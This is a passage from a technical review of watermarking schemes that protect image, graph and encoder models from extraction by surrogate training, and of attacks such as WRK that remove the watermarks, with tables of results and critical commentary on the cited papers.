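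Suppose each model has a single weight, t for the protected model and s for the surrogate, and L_KD is ½(s − t)². With s = 0, t = 1 and λ = 0.1, one step moves the surrogate to s′ = 0.1. Suppose also that the triggers work best at s = 2 and their loss is ½(s′ − 2)². Its derivative at s′ = 0.1 is −1.9. The second derivative of ½(s − t)² with respect to s and t is −1, so ∂s′/∂t = 0.1, and the gradient of the trigger loss with respect to t is −1.9 × 0.1 = −0.19. The owner therefore increases t, and the surrogate's next step takes it closer to 2.

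If the ordinary task needs t = 1, however, the protected model gets worse at it. A real network has millions of weights and so has more room to steer the surrogate while keeping its ordinary answers nearly the same. The complete update also includes the ordinary loss:

θ_T ← θ_T − μ · ( ∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α · ∂L_utility/∂θ_T )

Here μ is the protected model's learning rate. A larger α protects accuracy but weakens the watermark. Mei and colleagues set α to 50 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100.

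The method needs to start from trained models. When both models began with random weights, the protected model was only 36% accurate after 30 epochs. Starting from trained models, one epoch of rehearsal sharply raised the watermark's success rate in real surrogates, and the main experiments used three epochs. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes and 4.9 GB of memory on one graphics card, or a little over two minutes and 17.6 GB with larger batches. The second derivatives cause the heavy memory use, which would become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

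### How much carried over

By default, T2S uses 500 triggers. On CIFAR-10, these are images stamped with a pattern that captures the features of trucks, and their secret label is "frog". The protected models gave every trigger its secret label, while unmarked models did so for at most 0.3% of triggers on average. The table compares T2S with the stronger of two versions of SSW.

| Task | Scheme | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels | Surrogate, data-free |
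|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSW | 89.60% | 72.40% | 100% |
| | T2S | 99.87% | 97.56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSW | 92.73% | 34.75% | 100% |
| | T2S | 95.42% | 68.68% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSW | 89.28% | 88.02% | 98.72% |
| | T2S | 93.93% | 90.40% | 99.20% |

Rehearsal accounted for nearly all of the triggers' success on CIFAR-10. Without it, the same triggers worked only 3.7% of the time in soft-label surrogates. Rehearsal also raised the success rate for pictures from outside the task from 52% to 94%, and for triggers that combine two classes, as MEA-Defender's do, from 31% to 99.7%.

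The weakest result, 68.68% on CIFAR-100, came when the thief trained the surrogate on hard labels, whereas the surrogate simulated during watermark training always gets soft labels. This difference can't fully explain the low rate, since the rate with hard labels was over 90% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes. A 68.68% match is still ample evidence of copying, because unmarked models match about 0.1% of the triggers. With the weaker watermark, the thief also gets a less accurate model, at 59% compared with 70% for the protected model.

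T2S succeeds with hard labels, which tell the surrogate only the top class, so the rehearsal must have changed the top class for some ordinary queries. Those changes could be mistakes of the kind that Zhu and colleagues found in MEA-Defender. Mei and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 loss could still include a drop of 26 points in a single class.

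The thief's choices made little difference as long as the surrogate was a convolutional network. A wider network in place of ResNet-18 still matched 99.96% of the CIFAR-10 triggers. Two transformer surrogates matched 81% and 85%, but they were also less accurate. When the thief queried with images from other collections, the CIFAR-10 surrogates had success rates of at least 99.8%, and images from outside the task worked slightly better than the owner's own images. Mei and colleagues suggest that training on the main task partly suppresses the watermark on images like those in the training set, but not on unfamiliar ones.

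They also trained a second surrogate on the first one's answers to test whether the watermark faded with each copy. It still worked at least 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 96.7% on CIFAR-100. Pruning the surrogate hurt its accuracy before it seriously weakened the watermark. Accuracy began to fall sharply once more than half of the weights were removed, while the watermark still worked more than 90% of the time until over 70% were removed.

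The choice of source and target classes can matter more than these attacks. On CIFAR-10, the rate averaged 99.3% over all pairs, but it was 78% with cats as the source and dogs as the target.

### When the thief also has true labels

T2S did worse when the surrogate also learned from true labels. Mei and colleagues distilled each protected model into MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, using the owner's labelled training data and the protected model's soft labels. T2S's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 73.87%, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs, so some copies kept much less of the watermark than others. On CIFAR-100 it was 80.67%. SSW's success rate fell further, to about 60% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100.

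The watermark reaches a surrogate through small differences between the protected model's answers and an unmarked model's. When the student also trains on true labels, which lack these differences, the labels counteract the protected model's answers wherever the two disagree. In the one-weight example, the protected model's answers pull s towards a value above 1, while the true labels pull it back to 1. Removing misclassified queries weakened MEA-Defender for a similar reason. The change of architecture may also have weakened the watermark, but Mei and colleagues did not test its effect separately for this student.

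A thief with only part of the labelled training set could still mix true labels with the protected model's answers. The student in this test was more accurate than the ordinary surrogates (90.2% compared with 86.9%).

### A teacher that is easy to copy

If true labels weaken a watermark made of wrong answers, an owner could build one from correct answers instead. Zhu and colleagues train the protected model to correctly classify pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and use those pictures as triggers. They make the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They alter the starting noise, steer each step, and edit the result so that the picture still shows the intended object but fools a classifier.

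A good independent model might also recognise such pictures. The owner therefore keeps a control group of similar pictures that the protected model gets wrong. A model's score is its accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the controls. An independent model should do about equally well on both groups, and unmarked models scored between −1% and 0.2%.

Surrogates must also learn this unusual skill, but they often match a model's overall accuracy without imitating its behaviour on every input. Zhu and colleagues therefore try to make the protected model a "friendly teacher" that is easier to imitate in general. They cover small patches of each training image with random colours and penalise the model if its answer changes. They also apply a temperature to its soft labels, as in distillation. A third measure, training against the most damaging nearby change to the weights, resembles Gan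 and colleagues' method and mainly protects the watermark in stolen copies. The table compares the result with their own version of MEA-Defender, with the owner's training images as queries.

| Task | Protected model's accuracy, MEA-Defender / friendly teacher | Watermark in surrogate, MEA-Defender / friendly teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 94.0% | 87.8% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1% / 79.6% | 71.8% / 83.0% |
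| ImageNette | 87.9% / 98.0% | 49.3% / 68.0% |

The friendly teacher's watermark carries over to surrogates at least as well as MEA-Defender's and harms the protected model far less. The teacher classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so the transfer there does not depend on mistakes in its answers. Queries from outside the task raised the surrogate's score to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. The protected model was also no easier to fool with 200 altered pixels than an unmarked one.

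The temperature only helps against thieves who receive soft labels, because it never changes which class comes first. The score measures the difference between triggers and controls, so a surrogate that learns to recognise both would score zero. A thief who knows the method could attempt this by generating similar pictures and training on them. The closest test to this attack used fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which reduced the score to 56% and left the model 88.9% accurate.

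### Graph networks and hyperdimensional classifiers

Two studies from 2026 measured how much of a watermark reaches surrogates in other kinds of classifier. Neither tested MEA-Defender, SSW, T2S or the friendly teacher.

In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks against four watermarks and one fingerprint for graph neural networks. These models classify items in a graph by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. The table gives the results on Computers, a graph of products that people buy together.

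| Scheme | Verification on protected model | Verification on surrogate | Surrogate's agreement with protected model (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% | 84.3% |
| Integrity (fingerprint) | 100% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The surrogates of the RandomWM and ImperceptibleWM models were the closest copies in ordinary use, yet they kept little or none of the watermark. Integrity's 100% means only that the fingerprint matches itself. On most other graphs, SurviveWM was weak even before extraction, with a median verification rate of 22% on the protected models across seven of those graphs.

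BackdoorWM did far worse than 59% on RomanEmpire, a graph in which neighbours usually belong to different classes. Verification on surrogates there stayed between 0% and 5.9% in nine combinations of query budget and output type. A watermark that survives extraction on one dataset may therefore disappear on another, even when the thief sends more queries or receives more detailed answers.

In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) tested Adi and colleagues' approach on models meant for small, low-power devices. A hyperdimensional classifier turns each input into a vector, here of 10,000 numbers, and picks the class whose stored vector is most similar. They tested three such classifiers (Vanilla HDC, AdaptHD and OnlineHD) and ordinary neural networks. The models classified handwritten digits, clothing, spoken letters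 and human activity. The owner used 50 artificial patterns with random labels as triggers.

AdaptHD, OnlineHD and the neural networks learned an average of 48 to 50 of the triggers when triggers made up 1% of the training data. Vanilla HDC adds up the vectors of all the examples in a class, so the ordinary examples outweighed the triggers unless the owner repeated the triggers much more often. On the clothing task, vanilla HDC failed the stricter verification test even with half as many trigger examples as ordinary ones.

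The thief then queried each model with ordinary inputs, received hard labels, and trained a surrogate of the same type. The surrogates agreed with the protected models on 85% to 99% of test inputs, but every one failed verification. They matched between 3 and 9 of the 50 triggers on average, about as many as chance would produce with 6 to 26 classes. Poursiami and colleagues give the usual explanation that ordinary queries never come near such artificial triggers. By contrast, stolen copies of AdaptHD, OnlineHD and the neural networks still responded to at least 42 of the 50 triggers on average after further training on clean data.

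## Removing a watermark after extraction, and class-level watermarks

A thief who extracts a surrogate holds all of its weights and can attack it in the same ways as a stolen copy. Researchers rarely test extraction followed by removal. Mei and colleagues did compress their surrogates by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, more than 95% of the triggers still worked, though accuracy was already falling sharply. But compression involves no further training, which a thief with some correctly labelled images could also try.

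In November 2025, Xiao and colleagues studied a thief who extracts a surrogate model and then tries to remove its watermark using a few labelled images (for CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set). They built WRK, an attack designed to remove entangled watermarks, and then a watermark intended to withstand it.

### A single number for entanglement

They begin by defining how entangled a watermark is. At each layer l, take the average representation of the triggers, a_l, and of ordinary inputs, b_l, and compute the cosine of the angle between them. The entanglement is the smallest absolute value over all layers:

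RE = min over l of |a_l · b_l| / (‖a_l‖ ‖b_l‖)

Entanglement is 1 if the averages point the same way in every layer and 0 if they are at right angles in any layer. For example, averages of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. If another layer has averages of (1, 0) and (1, 7), its cosine is 0.14, and so is the entanglement of the whole network. Entanglement does not depend on the length of the averages, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) count as perfectly entangled even though a network could easily distinguish them.

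Xiao and colleagues link this entanglement metric to transfer with a theorem about linear models, which multiply the input by a matrix. If a thief fits such a model to the protected model's answers, every output of the surrogate is a weighted sum of those answers. When those answers are all at right angles to the secret answer, no weighted sum can equal it, and the watermark is lost. The theorem covers only this extreme case, and it concerns outputs, while the metric compares representations inside the network. The claim that more entanglement means more transfer therefore depends on experiments. Across several watermarks and backdoors, surrogates kept more of the triggers when entanglement was higher, and the triggers' success rate dropped sharply when entanglement was below about 0.3.

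A second theorem concerns resistance to removal, and assumes a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of fully connected layers. Let φ(x) be the derivatives of the output for input x with respect to all the weights. The product of φ for a trigger and φ for an ordinary input measures how much training on one changes the answer to the other. For N_w triggers X_w and N ordinary inputs X, the theorem states that

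‖φ(X_w) φ(X)ᵀ‖ ≥ N_w · N · RE

Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that backdoors with a large value on the left are harder to remove. The proof has gaps. It replaces a product of two average vectors with their cosine, which is valid only if the vectors are long enough, and it assumes that no layer makes a negative contribution, which can fail when the trigger and the ordinary input differ. It is also unclear whether a large value helps the owner, since it means that further training on ordinary images greatly changes the answers to triggers. The metric is best treated as a useful measurement supported by experiments rather than theorems.

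### The boundary beside every altered image

To make a trigger, an owner usually alters an ordinary image and gives the result a different label. For example, a picture of a truck keeps its label, but the same picture with a stamp added is labeled "frog". The network must then have a decision boundary, where its answer changes, somewhere between the two images. The thief doesn't know the stamp but has pictures of trucks, and so knows roughly where to look for that boundary.

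WRK makes large changes to some of the thief's images, in directions that increase the surrogate's error, and gives them random labels. It then trains the surrogate on these images and on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. This changes the surrogate's decision boundaries around ordinary images without reconstructing any trigger. WRK also resets the last layer and penalises similarity to its old weights, a step taken from an earlier method, FST.

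Xiao and colleagues compared WRK with eight earlier methods. Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and BTI-DBF search for triggers, CLP and fine-pruning delete neurons, and NAD, SEAM and FST retrain the network to stop responding to triggers. The table gives the share of triggers that still worked in CIFAR-10 surrogates. Blend is a backdoor that mixes a faint pattern into images.

| Treatment of the surrogate | EWE | MEA-Defender | Blend |
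|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.2% | 39.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 96.7% | 75.5% | 1.5% |
| I-BAU | 99.2% | 86.7% | 35.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 10.2% | 20.4% | 3.2% |
| CLP | 100% | 98.4% | 69.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 81.7% | 62.1% | 41.5% |
| NAD | 99.6% | 97.4% | 20.8% |
| SEAM | 10.2% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| FST | 5.3% | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| WRK | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Unmarked model, for comparison | 17.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

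WRK was the most consistent attack and lowered the surrogates' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. But FST did as well as WRK against both entangled schemes, and three of the earlier methods pushed EWE's trigger rate below that of an unmarked model, so the paper's claim that the eight earlier methods fail against entangled watermarks doesn't hold for these surrogates. WRK has a clearer advantage on stolen copies trained on ImageNette, where it left 11% of EWE's triggers working, compared with 69% for the best earlier method.

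The boundary explanation also fits some watermarks better than others. On stolen CIFAR-10 copies, redrawing the boundaries alone reduced EWE's success rate to 12%, and changing the last layer alone reduced it to 24%. The same steps left MEA-Defender's success rate at 72% and 7%, so nearly all of the effect came from changing the last layer. MEA-Defender's triggers join two images under a third label, which may put them further from any single ordinary image. On ImageNette, however, neither step removed this watermark by itself, and together they reduced its success rate to 4%.

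Xiao and colleagues write that WRK brings every watermark's trigger success rate below that of unmarked models, but in their results for stolen copies, 7.6% of MEA-Defender's triggers still worked, against 1.0% in an unmarked model. An owner with several hundred triggers could detect that difference. It might not prove copying, though, because WRK trains on random labels and might also raise the rate in a model that wasn't copied. The right comparison is with an unmarked model that has also been through WRK.

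A thief would also struggle to choose the settings, because without the trigger set they can't tell which ones have worked. Xiao and colleagues tried nine combinations of the size of the image changes and the strength of the last-layer penalty. On stolen copies, 1% to 91% of EWE's triggers survived, depending on the combination, as did 8% to 82% of MEA-Defender's. Choosing the largest image changes is safer, since it left at most 4% of EWE's triggers and 25% of MEA-Defender's, though it lowered accuracy by about 2.5 to 6 points.

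### Losing the watermark during extraction

Some thieves may not need a second step to remove the watermark after extraction. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which the thief first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into representations, on unlabelled images from another dataset, without querying the protected model. The thief then picks query images whose representations are widely spread, collects the protected model's hard labels for them, and trains a classifier on top of the encoder.

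When this thief queried with the whole CIFAR-10 training set, only 2.3% of MEA-Defender's triggers worked in the surrogate, compared with 45% after ordinary retraining. The surrogate was 87.5% accurate, slightly better than the protected model. For EWE, 5.5% of the triggers worked in the surrogate, but Luan and colleagues' protected model matched only 27% of them to begin with. Against margin-based watermarking, 10,000 queries produced a surrogate with 85% accuracy and a watermark success rate below 10%.

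Entanglement shapes the protected model's representations. A surrogate is less likely to reproduce these if it gets most of its own from another source. This probably also explains why transfer learning removed so many watermarks in Lukas and colleagues' tests.

### One class made of unrelated things

Xiao and colleagues designed Class-Feature Watermarks (CFW) to avoid creating the kind of boundary that WRK attacks. The triggers are unaltered images from outside the task, taken from several classes and all given one label. For CIFAR-10, the owner uses 150 images from ten classes of CIFAR-100 that don't appear in CIFAR-10. The network has to learn an invented class whose members share only the label the owner gave them. No trigger has an ordinary version with a different label, so WRK's altered trucks and frogs should not fall close to any of the triggers.

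The invented class shares its label with a real class, because adding a new output to the model would reveal the watermark. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues similarly gave an existing label to unrelated pictures, such as handwritten 1s, but an unmarked model is more likely to assign different labels to a varied set of pictures than to a set of handwritten 1s.

Foreign images carry over poorly by themselves, as Poursiami and colleagues found with artificial patterns. CFW therefore trains the network on the ordinary data and the triggers together, and then fine-tunes it with two additional losses:

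L = L_task − λ₁ · L_RepS + λ₂ · L_CD²

L_task keeps the model's answers on ordinary inputs close to those before fine-tuning and its answers on triggers at their secret label. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other terms. L_RepS, for "representation similarity", sums the cosine that defines the entanglement metric over the later layers, and training increases this sum.

L_CD², for "change of distance under distortion", is meant to hold the triggers together when somebody retrains the network. Ideally, the owner would minimise the differences between a future surrogate's outputs for every pair of triggers, but that surrogate doesn't exist yet. Xiao and colleagues approximate it as the protected model plus a small change to the weights, and assume that this change follows the directions in which ordinary images differ most. After several simplifications, including a restriction to the last layer, they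 get

L_CD² = (1/N_w²) · Σᵢⱼ |(h(x_j) − h(x_i)) · V|

where h(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer and V holds the main directions of variation among ordinary images. Suppose ordinary images vary mostly along the first of two coordinates. Triggers at (5, 1) and (5, 9) then add nothing to the loss, because extraction should hardly disturb the coordinate in which they differ. Triggers at (1, 5) and (9, 5) add a lot, and training pulls them together. The derivation assumes a classifier with two classes, so for larger tasks the owner computes V separately for each class.

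### Checking for a cluster

If the triggers stay close together, retraining may move all of them into another class at once, and the success rate then falls sharply even though the group is intact. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 250 triggers, WRK reduced the success rate from 100% to 19.6%, but a plot of the representations still showed a compact cluster. Many of the triggers had moved from the owner's label, 0 (airplane), to label 3 (cat).

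Xiao and colleagues call the second label the deformation label and count both:

label clustering = share of triggers given the owner's label + share given the deformation label

This needs only black-box access. The deformation label tends to be the class whose main direction of variation is most opposed to that of the owner's class, so the owner can predict it from the protected model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that triggers may instead move to different classes or spread over several, and they advise owners to choose a label with only one likely successor.

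An examiner with the weights can measure how compact the cluster is. Xiao and colleagues project the representations into two dimensions with t-SNE and take the average squared distance from the centre. On CIFAR-10 this was about 1,800 for an unmarked model, 270 for a surrogate and 490 for a surrogate after WRK. These figures are a rough guide because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances.

### Results on five tasks

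The table gives label clustering for two extraction attacks, each followed by WRK. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries on 14 topics.

| Task | Accuracy, unmarked → protected | Unmarked model | Stolen copy after WRK | MExMI surrogate, before → after WRK | ActiveThief surrogate, before → after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 93.3% | 12.0% | 96.7% | 94.0% → 79.3% | 88.0% → 74.7% |
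| CIFAR-20 | 81.6% → 81.3% | 6.7% | 96.7% | 85.3% → 70.7% | 81.3% → 64.7% |
| ImageNette | 88.1% → 85.4% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 86.7% → 76.7% | 83.3% → 73.3% |
| DBPedia | 98.2% → 98.0% | 15.4% | 94.9% | 97.3% → 88.7% | 94.3% → 80.6% |
| Speech Commands | 97.4% → 97.0% | 8.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% → 82.1% | 94.0% → 79.4% |

The abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% in surrogates after WRK, but the lowest entry in the table is 64.67%, for CIFAR-20 under ActiveThief. The published version of March 2026 repeats both figures. Either would be enough for an owner to win an ownership dispute, so the error matters little in practice.

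WRK reduced label clustering by 3 to 5 points in stolen copies and by 9 to 17 points in surrogates. Wen and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they fine-tuned EWE models, so a watermark that survives removal in the protected model may be weaker in a surrogate. Cleaning barely reduces the model's accuracy, and the ActiveThief surrogate for CIFAR-10 improved from 85.9% to 87.3%.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the two losses separately on CIFAR-10, along with the soft nearest neighbour loss from EWE. The last two columns give results for surrogates before any removal attack.

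| Version | Entanglement | Protected model's accuracy | Success rate in surrogate | Label clustering in surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.19 | 93.7% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.1% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| L_RepS only | 0.92 | 93.3% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| L_CD² only | 0.04 | 93.4% | 68.7% | 84.0% |
| Both | 0.75 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 94.0% |

L_RepS accounts for the transfer, since it reaches 94% label clustering without L_CD², which Xiao and colleagues credit with raising clustering from 70% to 94%. L_CD² does make the cluster more compact, and in their plots it keeps the triggers together during WRK even when the success rate drops below 20%.

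The ablation results don't fit the entanglement metric well. The version with an entanglement of 0.04 transferred better than the one with 0.19, and the full scheme at 0.75 did much better than the soft nearest neighbour loss at 0.85. If the least similar layer were the bottleneck, the version at 0.04 should have barely transferred.

The thief's choice of queries may have helped the watermark survive extraction. Both extraction attacks used images from outside the task. For CIFAR-20, for example, the queries included ImageNet pictures, and the watermark's triggers also came from ImageNet, though from different classes. EWE's results had varied greatly with the kind of query. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for a surrogate trained only on images from the task, where a watermark class made up of unrelated objects would be least likely to appear in the model's answers.

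### Does the second label lead to false claims?

Counting a match with either of two labels doubles the score an unmarked model would get by guessing at random, from 10% to 20% with ten classes. With 150 triggers, the threshold for a 5% risk of a false claim rises from about 14% to about 25%. All the surrogates in the table score well above the higher threshold, and the unmarked models score well below it.

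The second label also accounts for little of the success rate. When only the owner's label was counted, between 56% and 73% of the triggers still worked in surrogates after WRK. With both labels counted, the other schemes, EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend, scored between 16% and 22% in cleaned surrogates, which is about chance level.

An owner who chooses the deformation label after seeing the suspect's answers could create false evidence against an unmarked model. The unmarked CIFAR-10 model put 12% of the triggers in the two chosen classes and 88% in the other eight. If several source classes resemble deer, for example, that class could hold a large share of the 88%, and the owner could then name it as the deformation label. The commitment made before the dispute should therefore include both labels, and a judge should reject any substitute, even though the predicted deformation label is sometimes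 wrong.

Xiao and colleagues have two safeguards of their own. The owner can use a separately trained model to select images that it scatters over many classes. The owner must also check that the triggers aren't too unlike the task's data, because an unmarked model may put very strange inputs in one class. This check computes the distance d between the two sets of images with a standard statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, and allows a claim only if

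exp(−d²/σ²) ≥ 0.98

The value is 1 for identical distributions, so the rule requires d to be at most about 0.14σ. A smaller scale σ makes the rule stricter.

Both checks protect against honest mistakes, but a dishonest accuser can skip the first check and search for images that independent models all put in one class, the weakness that Liu and colleagues exploited with adversarial examples. To catch this, the judge would have to run the triggers on unmarked models too. Luan and colleagues recommend this comparison for every watermark. In one of their results, a surrogate matched 44% of a scheme's triggers, but this was not evidence of copying because unmarked models matched 45%.

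### The missing attack

WRK searches for boundaries between ordinary images and altered ones. CFW has no altered images, so surviving WRK shows that the design achieved its aim but is little evidence that it would survive other attacks. WRK wasn't the strongest method tested on CIFAR-10 surrogates, where it left label clustering at 79.3%, while Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF left it at 72.7% with about the same accuracy. Xiao and colleagues ran these other attacks only on CIFAR-10, so they could reduce label clustering on CIFAR-20 below the reported minimum of 64.7%.

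Xiao and colleagues also tested a thief who adds a second watermark of the same kind. The owner's label clustering stayed at 100% in stolen copies and at 93% or more in surrogates, while the thief's reached at most 63%. They then tested whether a thief could filter out the owner's queries with two standard anomaly detectors. Such detectors normally flag isolated points, but CFW packs its triggers tightly together, so they had the detectors flag unusually dense groups of queries instead. Both detectors did poorly. The better result had an AUC of 0.66, meaning that the detector ranked a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

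None of these thieves attacks the invented class itself. A thief who knew the scheme could collect pictures of many foreign objects and train the surrogate to give them varied answers, or build a filter that recognises anything outside the task. The thief in these experiments already has thousands of suitable pictures, left over from the extraction. Either attack might fail, since the owner's objects would differ from the thief's, and BlockDoor's filter missed most foreign pictures from a collection it hadn't seen. Xiao and colleagues report no such test, and Luan and colleagues' encoder-based extraction hasn't been tested against CFW either.

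## Watermarks in pre-trained image encoders

The thief in Luan and colleagues' attack trained an encoder before sending any queries. Many developers skip that work and download an encoder that someone else trained on a huge collection of images. They then add a small classifier for their own task, which researchers call the downstream task. Developers can use the same encoder to recognize traffic signs or to sort animal photographs.

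Most of these encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. It trains the network to give the two copies similar representations, and to give copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two representations. MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam are variations on the same idea.

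Copying a pre-trained image encoder costs far less than training one. Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, put the cost of pre-training a BYOL encoder on ImageNet at $5,714. They sent 50,000 unlabelled pictures to the encoder and trained a surrogate to return similar representations. The surrogate cost $64, including $50 in query fees. A classifier built on it was 94.6% accurate on STL-10, compared with 94.8% for one built on the original.

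A backdoor watermark makes a classifier assign a secret label to trigger inputs, but an encoder outputs representations instead of labels. The owner also doesn't know how a thief will use the encoder. If the thief sells access to the bare encoder, the owner can examine the representations it returns. If the thief adds a classifier, the owner sees only the predicted classes and couldn't have foreseen what those classes would be. For example, the owner can't use "frog" as the secret label if the thief's classifier only has classes for traffic signs.

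### A secret direction

SSLGuard is for the first situation, where the owner can see representations. It relies on two random directions in a high-dimensional space being almost always nearly perpendicular. For random vectors of 256 numbers, the cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. A cosine above 0.5 is more than eight standard deviations from the average.

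The owner draws a random secret vector of 256 numbers and covers 35% of each of 100 pictures with a trigger. She also trains a decoder, a small network that turns a representation into 256 numbers. To verify the watermark, she sends the triggered pictures to the suspect encoder, decodes the outputs, and counts how many have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the secret vector. She claims the encoder as hers if more than half do.

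That calculation assumes that the decoder's output is random when the encoder is unmarked. Cong and colleagues report a success rate of 0% on the original unmarked encoders, but they had trained each decoder to fail on the encoder it was tested on. Their better evidence is that each of three owners' keys also had a 0% success rate on the other two owners' encoders. An accuser could probably train a decoder to produce a chosen vector from anyone's encoder, so the owner has to commit to both the decoder and the triggers in advance.

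To make the watermark carry over to surrogates, the owner rehearses the theft, as in SSW. Each training round has three steps:

1. A simulated surrogate learns to match the protected encoder's representations of ordinary pictures.
2. The trigger and the decoder change so that the secret vector comes out of both the protected encoder and the surrogate, but not out of the unmarked encoder.
3. The protected encoder learns to produce the secret vector for triggers while staying close to the unmarked encoder on ordinary pictures.

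Cong and colleagues then stole each protected encoder in three ways, varying the surrogate's architecture and the query pictures. The table gives the range over the three attacks.

| Pre-training method | STL-10 accuracy, unmarked encoder | STL-10 accuracy, surrogates | Watermark success rate, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 78.3% | 72.1–73.2% | 99–100% |
| MoCo v2 | 88.9% | 87.1–89.0% | 90–96% |
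| BYOL | 94.8% | 92.3–93.8% | 98–100% |

Without the owner's simulated theft, the success rate in surrogates was 0% for all three encoders. However, the simulation was unusually close to the actual attacks. In two of the three attacks, the thief used the same 50,000 images as the simulation, and in the third, the other half of the same collection. Cong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs as queries to steal unmarked encoders, but did not repeat this for the watermark. EWE's very different results suggest that the choice of queries could matter a great deal.

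The watermark also held up well in stolen copies. Adding noise to the inputs or embedding a second watermark left the success rate at 100%. The lowest rate was 50%, after pruning 40% of the BYOL encoder. Cong and colleagues take this as a sign that their threshold is reasonable, but their rule requires more than 50%, so the ownership claim would fail. Fine-tuning the pruned encoder restored the watermark. However, the thief in that test fine-tuned on the protected encoder's own outputs, which carry the watermark, and a thief with other training data would avoid those outputs.

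### Verifying through somebody else's classifier

SSLGuard's decoder needs the encoder's representations, so it stops working once the thief adds a classifier and hides them. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *AWEncoder*, compute a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, pulls the unmarked encoder's representation of it towards that of a secret key picture. They then train the encoder until the pattern has almost no effect. Adding the pattern changed the answers of classifiers built on marked encoders for 4% to 11% of pictures, compared with 68% to 86% for classifiers built on unmarked encoders.

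This works for any downstream task and needs only hard labels. But an encoder trained to resist such patterns for ordinary security reasons might also pass the test. Fine-tuning also weakened the mark. In a marked SimCLR encoder, a measure of how far the pattern moves the representations rose from 0.4 to as much as 25, compared with 101 in an unmarked encoder.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, do the reverse and make the encoder react strongly. They train it to give all trigger inputs nearly the same representation, whatever picture lies underneath. For an encoder e, pictures xᵢ and xⱼ, and a small stamped pattern w, the watermark loss is

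L = −Σ cos( e(xᵢ ⊕ w), e(xⱼ ⊕ w) ), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

A second term keeps the encoder useful. The 8,000 pictures for this training come from several unrelated collections, so the pattern should also work on pictures from tasks the owner has never seen.

Any classifier that receives nearly identical representations will give nearly identical answers. The owner can't predict which class the triggers will land in, but she can check whether they land together. Lv and colleagues measure this with the Shannon entropy of the predicted classes,

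H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of inputs that the classifier puts in class c. Ten equally common classes give an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a single class gives 0. If 85% of the triggers fall in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 1.1.

The owner computes the entropy H for several batches of ordinary pictures, each with equal numbers from every class, and for a batch of triggers. She then measures how far the triggers' entropy falls below the median, using the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, and counts an index above 3 as proof. If the median is 3.30 bits, the MAD is 0.02 and the triggers' entropy is 1.1, the index is 2.2 / (1.4826 × 0.02), or about 74. It is this large because entropy varies little between batches of ordinary pictures.

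Lv and colleagues tested five kinds of image encoder on up to four downstream tasks each. The index exceeded 3 in all 19 combinations, ranging from 3.67 to 99.45, while no unmarked encoder scored above 0.67. If the entropies followed a normal distribution, an index of 3 would give a false claim about once in 700 tries. Reducing that rate to one in a million would require an index of 4.75, which three of the 19 combinations did not reach.

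Fine-tuning every layer on the downstream task did not hurt the watermark, though the separate fine-tuning attacks used low learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001. Pruning brought the index below 3 only when it removed 90% of the weights, which left the image classifiers about 17.5% accurate. SSLGuard's triggers passed the same entropy test on only one of four tasks. That comparison is a little unfair to SSLGuard, because Cong and colleagues never meant it to work through a classifier and because the comparison used a trigger covering 1.56% of the picture instead of 35%.

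### The cluster gives the watermark away

Lv and colleagues plotted the representations of their triggers and found them clustered apart from all ordinary pictures, but still considered the watermark stealthy. Neural Cleanse flagged three of four downstream classifiers, but the patches it recovered didn't overlap with the real trigger, and retraining the models on those patches left its anomaly index above 3. A filter for isolated inputs caught about 1% of the triggers, presumably because the triggers sit close together.

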